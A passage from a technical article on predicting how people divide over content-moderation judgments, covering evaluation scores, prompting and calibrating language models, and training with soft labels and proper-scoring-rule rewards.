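Small panels limit these correlations as well. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. A model that predicted the 100-person splits perfectly would therefore reach only 0.44 when tested against three votes per item. With 10 votes the limit is 0.74, and with 20 it is 0.85. A published correlation of 0.4 could therefore come from poor predictions or nearly perfect ones, depending on the number of annotators.

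### Separating agreed from disputed items

An average score can hide that a model does well on easy items and badly on disputed ones, or the reverse. Kohli sorted the test items into thirds by how much annotators disagreed and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) for each third.

| Training | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
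| Heavy label smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Real splits | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing did best on the most disputed third of items, but only because it made the model's predictions uncertain on every item. On the least disputed items, its error was more than twice that of the model trained on real splits in human judgments, so testing only on disputed items would have led to choosing the wrong model.

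Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, propose using different measures for questions on which annotators agree and questions on which they disagree. They tested six models on 300 TikTok posts from PoliTok-DE, a dataset about the 2024 state election in Saxony. Annotators had answered five questions about each post. The researchers divided these into agreed and disputed questions at a chance-corrected agreement of 0.667. The agreed questions were whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it was about Saxony (0.74). The disputed questions were whether it was intolerant (0.48) and two about kinds of entertainment.

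On the agreed questions, the F1 score measured how well each model's majority answer over five runs matched the annotators' majority. On the disputed questions, the Brier score and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured how far the share of runs that answered "yes" was from the share of annotators who did. A test that used only agreed questions would have missed a difference between two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model. Both had an F1 score of 0.95 on whether posts were political, but on intolerance the medium-sized version had a Brier score of 0.17 and the largest had 0.31, where lower is better.

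However, a model that answered "50%" for every post would have a Brier score of at most 0.25, if the score is the plain squared difference, as the description suggests. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models often capture disagreement better, but on the question about light entertainment, all six models did worse than this, with scores from 0.26 to 0.38. Jensen–Shannon divergence favours overstating the majority when panels are small. If each panel is a single vote from a population split 60–40, the best-scoring prediction for the majority's share is about 66%.

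Dividing by question is also crude. Annotators will disagree about some posts even on a question with high overall agreement, and the protocol replaces those disagreements with a majority label. Dividing by item solves this but distorts the scores if the evaluator uses the same votes to sort items and score predictions. When 20% of a population would object, a panel of five splits 3–2 in one direction or the other about 26% of the time. Those items land in the "disputed" group, where a correct report of 20% looks far too low. Ni and colleagues' high-disagreement subset has this problem because they selected it by the observed votes.

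The solution is to sort the texts using some raters' labels and score against other raters' labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) holds out one of three human annotators at a time and compares the models' labels with that person's. In the studies with more reliable annotators, average agreement across 13 models fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts people disagreed on. That comparison uses single labels, but the same approach works for predicted splits if there are enough raters for two panels.

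Groups based on level of agreement may be too coarse to be useful when there are few annotators. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) divides Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people, into full agreement, partial agreement and full disagreement. The partial agreement group contains 80% of the comments, so it can include both a 4–1 vote and a much more even one.

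### A minimum scorecard

A useful evaluation needs at least five results: a proper score, a distance suited to the label type, the noise floor, results by level of agreement, and results by group. Some papers already report part of this, such as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), which gives both the soft Brier score and Manhattan distance.

Suppose ten women and ten men judge whether each of 1,000 comments is harassment. On 700 comments, 5% of women and 5% of men would say yes. On the other 300, 70% of women and 30% of men would. The model reports 10% for each of the 700 comments and 40% for each of the 300. A separate panel sorts the comments into clear and disputed.

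| | Soft Brier score | Noise floor | Typical error without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments and raters | 0.0096 | 0.0048 | 7 points |
| Clear comments | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 5 points |
| Disputed comments | 0.0205 | 0.0105 | 10 points |
| Women's votes | 0.0384 | 0.0096 | 17 points |
| Men's votes | 0.0144 | 0.0096 | 7 points |

(The scores count only the "harassment" share. The last column is the square root of the score minus the floor.)

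The average total variation is about 8 points. For a severity scale, the team would use the ranked probability score and the Wasserstein distance instead. The team should also score a simple model that always reports the average share, here 18.5%, to check that the real model has learned something. The simple model scores 0.047, about five times worse than the real model.

Distances have a noise floor too, but it is harder to calculate. Baan and colleagues estimated a realistic best result by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treating them as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors were often much larger than those of this sample. The sample's errors were slightly too small, however, because its 20 votes were also among the 100 used for scoring. Drawing the two sets from different raters would correct this.

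In the example, the model is typically 17 points off for women, although its overall result looks respectable, with half the score due to noise. On the disputed comments, it predicts 40% when 70% of women would object. If the forum wants to know why women are leaving, it should choose its model by the results in the women's row.

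## Getting the prediction from an existing model

A forum can predict how its users would divide over a post by asking a general language model, then correcting the answers with a modest number of its users' votes. This avoids having to train a model first. The forum's choices at either step can change the reported split by tens of percentage points.

### Stated percentages, repeated answers and word probabilities

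The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage. The team describes the users, asks what share of them would object to the post, and gets an answer such as "35%".

Another method is to ask the model for a verdict many times and count the answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. If four of ten answers are "yes", the predicted share is 40%. Ten answers are a small sample, though. If the model has a 50% chance of answering "yes", the share among ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

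The team can avoid that sampling error by using the model's word probabilities. Before a model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. The team can ask for a one-word answer, read the probabilities of "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and rescale them to add up to 100%. For example, probabilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 become a split of 60/30/10.

Commercial services may return only the most probable words. Bisharat and colleagues received the top 15 from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. For 97% of comments, at least one severity label was missing from the list, and they had to count its probability as zero. They ran another model, Qwen3.6-27B, on their own computer and got probabilities for every label.

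A more basic problem with repeated answers and word probabilities is that they measure how consistently a model gives a verdict, and a model can be consistent about a post that divides people. Suppose a model correctly expects 60% of users to call a post hateful. If the team repeatedly asks which label most users would choose, the right answer is "hateful" every time, and the team will report 100%. The right answer would be 60% if the team asked what percentage of users would call the post hateful.

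A few researchers have tried other methods. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, had a model predict each annotator's next label from examples of their past labels, then added up the predictions. The splits were competitive with other entries, but the method needs a labelling history for every annotator. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, told models that three annotators had judged a comment and asked how many had called it sexist. That suits a test against a panel of three, but it limits the possible answers to 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

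### A sample prompt

This prompt asks how a forum's users would apply a rule:

> Predict how a group of people would answer a question about a post.
>
> Group: adults who posted in this gaming forum in the past month. About a fifth are women.
>
> Question: "Does this post break the rule below?"
>
> Rule: Do not insult or exclude other players because of their sex, race, religion or disability.
>
> What they see: the post and the five messages before it.
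>
> People may divide because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack context, or because they draw the line in different places. They may also agree almost completely. Briefly describe who would answer yes and why, and who would answer no and why. Then, on a separate line, give the percentage who would answer yes.
>
> Messages: [text]

To predict opinions instead, the team would delete the rule and change the question to "Do you object to this post?" Without the line about the group, the model might predict the wrong people's judgments. The line about what people see is there because a model given the whole thread may otherwise predict the votes of people who have seen more than the annotators did. The prompt mentions near-agreement because discussing only disagreement might push every answer towards 50%.

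A model given the annotators' guideline may still apply it differently than they do. Bazaid and Zubiaga included the annotators' definition of sexism in their prompts for GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model. The definition helped, but the model still labeled too many Arabic comments about gender as sexist, including religious advice on modesty.

### Sixty ways of asking

Ni and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these methods in a 2025 study, revised in January 2026. They tested models at five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a chat model that answered at once, the same model told to reason step by step, and a reasoning model. They tried each with and without five examples, and took the prediction either from percentages the model stated or from its repeated answers, for a total of 60 settings.

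The chat models were trained on people's preferences between answers, and the reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

The five datasets covered hate speech on Gab, preferences between chatbot answers, and whether Reddit comments expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 random items and a separate set of 200 disputed items, on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes. The table shows how often the first option came closer to the human shares.

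| Comparison | Random items | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage over ten sampled answers | 92.5% | 98% |
| Reasoning model over chat model | 62% | 18% |
| Chat model with step-by-step reasoning over without | 72% | 70% |
| Five examples over none | 41% | 37% |

Stated percentages also did better than sampled answers in 95% of comparisons on variance correlation, which measures how well a model identifies the items that divide people. Their errors could be much smaller. On disputed Gab posts, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's stated percentages were off by 26 points on average, while its sampled answers were off by 48. A unanimous prediction would be off by 33 to 67 points on such posts, so the model's ten sampled answers per post must usually have nearly all agreed.

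Part of this advantage comes from the question the model was asked. When Ni and colleagues sampled answers, they asked for the label that most annotators would choose, so a perfect model would have given the same answer every time, producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. Accordingly, sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The experiment is good evidence for asking directly for a percentage, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if the model answered each time as a different member of the population.

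### Why reasoning models did worse on disputed items

To explain the 18%, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different percentages. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. V3's responses covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1's response included the point that "the left" is not a protected group, while V3's included the argument that people on the left might take offence. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer leads models to focus on the least debatable parts of a prompt.

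If that explanation is right, the same habit of assuming that everyone applies the rule alike could help with questions about trained reviewers. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed 94% of the time when they had detailed guidelines, so the assumption is a fair approximation for such reviewers, though a poor one for the public.

The 18% also exaggerates the difference between the models. In the cases the researchers read, R1's percentages were usually further from 50% than V3's, and hedged predictions do well on disputed items, as heavy label smoothing did in Kohli's test. Predicting 50% for every disputed item here would be off by at most 17 points, while the prompted models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt. On random items, where many posts are clear, the reasoning models came closer than the chat models more often than not.

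More reasoning didn't help much. Ni and colleagues inserted "Wait" where reasoning models would have stopped, to make them continue, and rarely found a significant improvement. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a reasoning model produced many splits for each item, and a second model scored the reasoning behind each split and picked the best split. According to the paper's title, this method cannot yet handle annotators' disagreements.

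Prompts with examples did better in 80% of comparisons on hate speech, but on chatbot preferences, examples never brought the predicted shares closer to the actual shares. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Larger models were usually better, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error sizes are weak evidence of what current models can do. The objection to counting verdicts applies to models of any age, but the comparison between chat and reasoning models might not hold for newer ones.

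### Evidence from newer models

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested 14 much newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Yadav asked each model for the probability that a comment was toxic. The chance that a model scored a toxic comment above a non-toxic one ranged from 84% for Grok 4.6 to about 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used only 56 comments, and Yadav warns that the individual scores are noisy.

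The probe shows that current models can identify toxic comments, but it doesn't show that they can predict how raters will split. Yadav asked for the probability that a comment was toxic and compared it with the majority label. The models' calibration errors on that measure were between 0.05 and 0.19. Yadav selected comments across the whole range of rater splits. If the share of raters who flagged each comment was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a model that reported every share perfectly would have an error of about 0.25, worse than all 14 models tested. The dataset records those shares, so anyone with the models' answers could score the answers against them.

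*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compared newer models with human splits, but only small models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments, the researchers asked each model 40 times which of 28 labels described its emotions. They did the same for 2,000 other texts with a similar question that used rating scales. This produced 640,000 answers in total.

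On the Reddit comments, the spread of a prompted model's answers correlated weakly with the spread of the annotators' labels, at 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, reached 0.47 after training on the dataset. With three to five annotators per comment, even perfect predictions would score well below 1. The prompted models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on ones that readers have to infer, such as approval. In moderation, a similar weakness would affect predictions for sarcasm and veiled threats.

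The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's answers closer to the human splits, but for GPT-5.4-mini the distance fell only from 0.575 to 0.554, on a scale from 0 to 1. More random answers do not necessarily split the way people's answers do. The prompt asked for the model's own reading of each text, so this study, like Yadav's, does not show how well new models can state what percentage of people would give each answer.

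### Temperature scaling

If a model's percentages are wrong in a regular way, a team can correct them without changing the model. The usual correction, temperature scaling, works like the sampling temperature but changes the reported probabilities instead of the choice of words. For each label *k*, the new probability *q*ₖ depends on the old one, *p*ₖ, and a single number *T*:

*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

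A *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With *T* = 2, a prediction of 96/3/1 becomes about 78/14/8, and with *T* = 3 it becomes about 65/21/14. The order of the labels never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct a wrong verdict.

The team chooses the *T* that best fits some labelled comments. Most developers use majority labels, which favour overconfidence here as they do in expected calibration error. If every comment divides people 60 to 40 and the model always picks the more popular label, the best-fitting *T* will push its confidence towards 100% with majority labels, but bring it to 60% with individual votes.

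In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the human splits, using nine combinations of model and dataset. In all nine, the temperature fitted to majority labels matched the splits less well. Its Brier scores were only 0.002 to 0.003 higher (worse) for photographs of everyday objects, but 0.045 to 0.134 higher for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. For those judgments, the temperature fitted to the splits was two to three and a half times as high as the one fitted to majority labels. The language models had at most 340 million parameters, and on one dataset they were right only about half the time, so the gap may differ for current models.

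Fitting a model to majority labels can make it worse at predicting how annotators split, even if it was trained on those splits. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), adjusting such a model's temperature to match majority labels reduced its expected calibration error from 0.193 to 0.079 but increased the distance between its predictions and the annotators' splits from 0.490 to 0.528.

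### Calibration maps

Temperature scaling treats all labels alike, so it can't correct a model that calls too many comments "severe". A calibration map can. Bisharat and colleagues used this one:

*q* = softmax(*W* log *p* + *b*)

Here *p* is the list of the model's probabilities for mild, moderate and severe, and softmax turns any three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The map has 12 parameters: nine in the grid *W*, which set how much each old probability affects each new one, and three in the list *b*, which raise or lower each label's probability. If *W* has 1/*T* along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *b* is zero, the map is the same as temperature scaling.

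They tested both corrections on their 9,553 cyberbullying comments from Instagram. All five annotators agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of the comments. The base model was DeBERTa, a small language model the researchers had trained on majority labels. They divided the data into ten parts and kept each thread within one part, so they never tested the model on a thread it had been trained on.

| Method | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
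|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-parameter map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter map fitted to splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on splits, then the same map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Sampling-noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, achieved half of the possible improvement because the original model was badly overconfident. Retraining on the splits improved on the map by only 0.007. If the floor is raised to about 0.086 to correct for small panels, temperature scaling achieves 54% of the possible improvement, the map fitted to splits 72% and retraining 75%.

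Bisharat and colleagues also fitted a single temperature to the splits. Using splits instead of majority labels improved the score by about 0.02 with either method, from 0.182 to 0.161 for the temperature and from 0.164 to 0.144 for the map. A team that can't fit a full map still benefits from fitting a temperature to the splits.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed nearly all of this. The five best of the 11 systems in the accuracy test had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70 against the majority label. Applying the map to the model trained on majority labels halved its Brier score but barely changed its F1 score, which went from 0.685 to 0.682.

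### What calibration doesn't fix

Much of the improvement came from learning typical splits rather than learning which comments are disputed. Bisharat and colleagues tried a simple lookup that reported the average split for each of the model's three verdicts, "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Although it could report only three splits, its Brier score was 0.154, close to the map's 0.144. Even for the model trained on splits, the map raised the correlation between the model's confidence measure and annotators' disagreement only from 0.12 to 0.14. A moderator could therefore see percentages that are accurate on average and still not know which comments would divide people.

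The models' predictions matched the annotators' votes least well when the annotators all agreed. Their Brier scores were 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments with a 3–2 vote. A model would score 0.32 if it predicted a 60/40 split when all five annotators chose the same label. According to the researchers, this happens because models trained on vote splits rarely make confident predictions.

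Chance probably accounts for some of the poor fit too. If the population divided 55/35/10 over every comment, about 5.6% of five-person panels would still be unanimous. A larger panel might therefore disagree about some of the 392 unanimous comments. Others are probably clear cases, since 16% of comments with a "severe" majority were unanimous, compared with 2% of those with a "mild" majority. Asking 20 more people about each unanimous comment would show how often the models were wrong to predict disagreement.

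The splits also leave out some of the disagreement a moderator would want to know about, because Bisharat and colleagues dropped votes for "not cyberbullying" before calculating the shares. If three annotators rated a comment severe and two saw no bullying, the target was 100% severe.

The benefit of the map didn't carry over to two other datasets: EPIC, a collection on irony, and ConvAbuse, a set of messages to chatbots rated on a five-level scale of abuse. The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved after each step.

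| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to splits | Training on splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling provided most of the gain on all three datasets. The map added nothing on EPIC and made the fit worse on ConvAbuse. With five levels, a map of this form has 30 parameters, so it may have fitted noise. A team should start with a temperature fitted to individual votes and keep a larger map only if it does better on comments left out of the fitting.

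Other corrections are just as uneven. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* tested isotonic regression, which fits a separate curve for each label and requires only that the curve never falls as the prediction rises. This reduced the distance between the predicted and human splits by 12 to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B, whose predictions were the closest before correction.

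### Correcting a prompted model

A map can also correct the word probabilities of a model that wasn't trained for the task. Bisharat and colleagues gave two models the annotators' instructions with one example for each severity level. Qwen3.6-27B had a Brier score of 0.342 before the map and 0.149 after it, nearly as good as the specially trained model with the same map. GPT-4o-mini, which had reported an average confidence of 96%, scored 0.160 with the map. Both results are close to the simple lookup's 0.154, so they don't show that either model could tell disputed comments from clear ones.

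The same approach should work for stated percentages, and it needs only one vote per post. Suppose a model states 70% for 200 posts, and the forum asks one randomly chosen user about each. If 110 users object, the average share of users who object is about 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the forum should lower the model's 70% to about 55%. The forum can't tell from these votes which posts are more disputed than others, but the correction doesn't require that information.

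That is why Bisharat and colleagues' map had the same Brier score, 0.146, with one vote per comment as with five. A platform that has kept its annotators' individual votes may therefore already have enough data. Majority labels and senior reviewers' decisions can't be used in their place.

The number of human-rated comments still matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a simple rescaling of the scores that language models give when they evaluate text. With fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rescaling helped.

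## Training a model to predict the split

Correcting a model's percentages barely improves its ability to tell disputed posts from clear ones. Training the model on how people split might improve it more, because the training data includes which posts divided people. In Bisharat and colleagues' test, though, training on splits did only a little better than a good correction, so a forum should try the correction first. If the forum still decides to train the model, the target or reward it chooses determines whether the model learns to predict the split or only the majority's answer.

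### Soft labels and smoothed labels

A classifier learns by adjusting its probabilities to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ *p̂*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Here *q*ₖ is the model's probability for label *k*, and *p̂*ₖ is the target probability. Ordinary training sets the target to 100% for the majority label, while soft-label training sets it to the share of annotators who chose each label.

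Label smoothing also lowers the target below 100%, but by the same amount for every comment. The table shows the three targets for each of the two harassment comments from the start. Each target lists "moderate" first and "severe" second. Smoothing here replaces 20% of each majority label with an even split.

| Target | Comment A (3–2 vote) | Comment B (5–0 vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100/0 | 100/0 |
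| Smoothed majority label | 90/10 | 90/10 |
| Soft label | 60/40 | 100/0 |

Only the soft labels differ between A and B, so only they can teach the model which comments divide people.

A soft label from five votes is noisy, but much of the noise averages out over many similar comments. Training on a 60/40 target has the same effect as training on five copies of the comment, three labelled "moderate" and two labelled "severe". One vote per comment therefore also works if there are enough comments. However, a model that sees the same single votes many times can memorise them, and it will then predict nearly 100% for whichever label the one annotator chose. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used only one pass through the training data, which favours calibrated predictions.

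Cross-entropy ignores the order of labels on a severity scale. Ignatev and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa to minimise the Wasserstein distance to the annotators' ratings of sarcasm. Its error was 0.800, close to the 0.792 they got by prompting the much larger GPT-4o. But on small panels, minimising this distance trains the model to leave out small minorities. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Narrow Decision Models* by adding the ranked probability score to the log score, though they leave open whether the addition helps.

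Soft targets can also obscure the cause of a split. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained a decision model on three kinds of target. The target was 100% for the correct answer if there was one, the annotators' split if they disagreed, and an even split if the text lacked the evidence needed to answer. This suits a model that has to signal when it shouldn't be trusted, but it means a reported 50% can reflect either a value disagreement or a missing fact. A forum could distinguish the two by training a separate output for "needs more context".

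### Why matching the majority teaches full confidence

Soft-label training works directly on the model's probabilities for the labels. Many language models instead write some reasoning and then a number, and developers often train these models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

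Suppose a share *p* of raters would call a post harassment, and the model answers "harassment" with probability *q*. If the reward is 1 for matching the majority and *p* is above one half, the average reward is *q*, which is highest when *q* = 1.

Comparing the answer with one randomly chosen rater's vote doesn't solve this. The average reward is then

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1),

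which still rises with *q* whenever *p* is above one half. If 60% of raters would say "harassment", a model that always says so earns 0.60 on average, and a model that says so 60% of the time earns 0.52. The reward therefore trains the model to give the majority's answer every time, and anyone who counts its repeated answers will get a split of 100 to 0.

Now let the model state the share *q* as a number. Let *y* be 1 if a randomly chosen rater says "harassment" and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be 1 minus the Brier loss, or 1 − (*q* − *y*)². The average over raters is

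*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The model can't affect the first two terms. The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true share, even though each reward uses only one vote.

The vote has to come from a random rater. If a developer uses the majority label as *y*, then *y* is always 1 for a post that 60% of raters call harassment, and the best answer is again 100%.

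The reward is also a weak signal. For this post, answering 50% earns 0.75 on average, only 0.01 less than the correct answer of 60%. But the reward for answering 60% is either 0.64 or 0.84, depending on a single vote. A model therefore needs votes on many posts to learn from such small differences in average reward.

### Judging with Confidence

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this reward on the related task of predicting what share of raters would prefer one chatbot answer to another. They trained two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using up to 50,000 labels for each method.

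For supervised training, they used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the model learned to write the observed share, such as "0.7". For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 prompts with one label each. The Brier reward was the one derived above, set to 0 if the answer contained no readable number. The log reward was the log score, with probabilities limited to the range 0.1% to 99.9%. They proved that under either reward the best strategy is to state the same number every time for a given prompt.

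The table gives the mean squared error against the split among ten labels on 1,000 other prompts.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Word probabilities, no training | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Word probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised, number only | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Supervised, reasoning then number | 0.103 | 0.103 |
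| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward did best on both models. Li and colleagues report that their methods reduced the error by 18 to 51% compared with the untrained models' stated percentages. But compared with temperature scaling, the Brier reward reduced it by 9% for Gemma and 24% for Qwen. For Gemma, the other three trained versions were all worse than temperature scaling.

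Part of the gain came from picking the more popular answer more often, which temperature scaling can't do. Gemma's top answer matched the majority's 81% of the time with temperature scaling and 87% after training with the Brier reward. The errors were still large. With ten labels per prompt, sampling noise adds at most 0.025 to the mean squared error, so Gemma's predictions were typically off by 23 to 28 percentage points.

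Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, wrote all the labels used for training and for these scores, each time playing one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concise answers or an everyday user. The everyday user had four times the weight of each of the others. The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict how another model's personas split. People differ in many more ways than a two-sentence persona instruction can describe, and they don't all share one model's gaps in knowledge, so their splits may be harder to learn.

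Li and colleagues used human judgments in two further tests, but neither compared a predicted split with a human one. In the first, the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority of three annotators on 73% of items, compared with 66% for GPT-4. In the second, people preferred the older of two Gemma chatbots in 43% of comparisons, and the closest prediction of that overall rate was 37%.

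The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than supervised training in general, since reinforcement learning had ten times as many prompts. When Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, Qwen did worse than it had with one label on each of 50,000 prompts. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of prompts in the larger set. A forum should probably spread its training votes over many posts, as it would when correcting a model's percentages.

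Before training, Qwen's stated shares depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt. Training greatly reduced this side effect of prompting. Qwen's two predictions for the same pair, one for each order, should add up to 100%. They missed that total by an average of 35 points before training and 10 points after training with the Brier reward. The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of the improvement. A team that trains on severity labels could likewise vary their order in the prompt.

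### Choosing the rule and the normalisation

Every proper scoring rule has the same best answer, but a model trained for a limited time never quite reaches it, and the rules differ in which mistakes they penalize most. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compared five rules by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and testing it on 965 others. The math is the same as for moderation, with an event's outcome in place of a rater's vote.

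| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8), stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

(Lower scores are better. A token is a word or part of a word.)

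Training helped under every rule, and four of the five gave similar Brier scores. The exception was the rule that concentrates on posts near 50%, which also gave the worst calibration and the longest answers. This is a warning for moderation, where that rule would be tempting because the posts near 50% are the disputed ones.

Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. Average calibration error was 0.043 with the log reward and 0.066 with the Brier reward, though individual runs overlapped. Both sets of models were equally good at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. A statistical breakdown of the errors suggested that the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models were less biased and gave steadier answers. The Brier reward was clearly better in Li and colleagues' experiment, so a team should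 try both on its own data. Taking the median of five answers improved the score of every model in the main comparison, so it is worth doing with either reward.

Normalisation can do more damage than a poor choice of rule. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same question. The standard version then divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues left out this division because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which answers happened to be in the group.

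Suppose 60% of raters would object to a post, and the model writes two answers, 70% and 80%.

| Sampled vote | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (60% of the time) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.05 in favour of 80% |
| Doesn't object (40% of the time) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 in favour of 70% |

On average, the Brier reward favours 70% by 0.03, which is right because 70% is closer to the truth. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the difference in reward the same size whichever way the vote goes, so the more common vote determines the result and training favours 80%. The same thing happens in larger groups when the answers are close together, and it continues until the model states 100%. Although the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a reward for matching the majority. Using the split among many raters instead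 of a single vote reduces the problem, because the reward then depends much less on chance.

Turtel and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, training no longer optimizes only for accurate probabilities, so an initially overconfident model may stay partly overconfident. Li and colleagues kept a small penalty of this kind.

### When a direct loss is better

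If a model gives a probability for each label and the developer already has raters' votes, reinforcement learning adds noise for no benefit. Antunes and colleagues explain why with a short identity. Suppose the model picks label *a* at random with its own probability *q*ₐ and receives the reward *y*ₐ − *q*ₐ, where *y*ₐ is 1 if the rater chose that label and 0 otherwise. The average training step is

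Σ *q*ₐ(*y*ₐ − *q*ₐ)∇ln *q*ₐ = Σ (*y*ₐ − *q*ₐ)∇*q*ₐ = −½∇Σ (*q*ₐ − *y*ₐ)²,

where ∇ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is half the step that would come from minimising the Brier score directly. Both methods therefore move the model the same way on average, but the direct loss doesn't depend on which label the model happened to pick.

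Gan and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their model reached 72.0% accuracy with a direct loss and 71.7% with reinforcement learning, a difference that could be due to chance. The direct loss combined cross-entropy with the Brier score, and removing the Brier score raised the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.104. These results are for tasks with a single correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about predicting splits.

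Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer sees only the outcome of the system's action. In an example from Antunes and colleagues, software sends a court document to one department, and the developer learns whether that department was right but not which other one would have been. Reinforcement learning also suits a model that writes reasons before its number, because the gradient of a direct loss can't easily pass through the choice of each word. Supervised training on written numbers is a poor substitute when each post has only one vote, since the model would learn to write "0" or "1". A forum that needs only a percentage should use a direct loss.

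### The systems in LeWiDi-2025

LeWiDi-2025 tested many of these ideas on human judgments. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and the top three in the soft-label ranking all predicted individual annotators and then combined the predictions into a split. The table shows how far their predicted splits were from the annotators' splits, so lower is better.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
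|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most common split for every item | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

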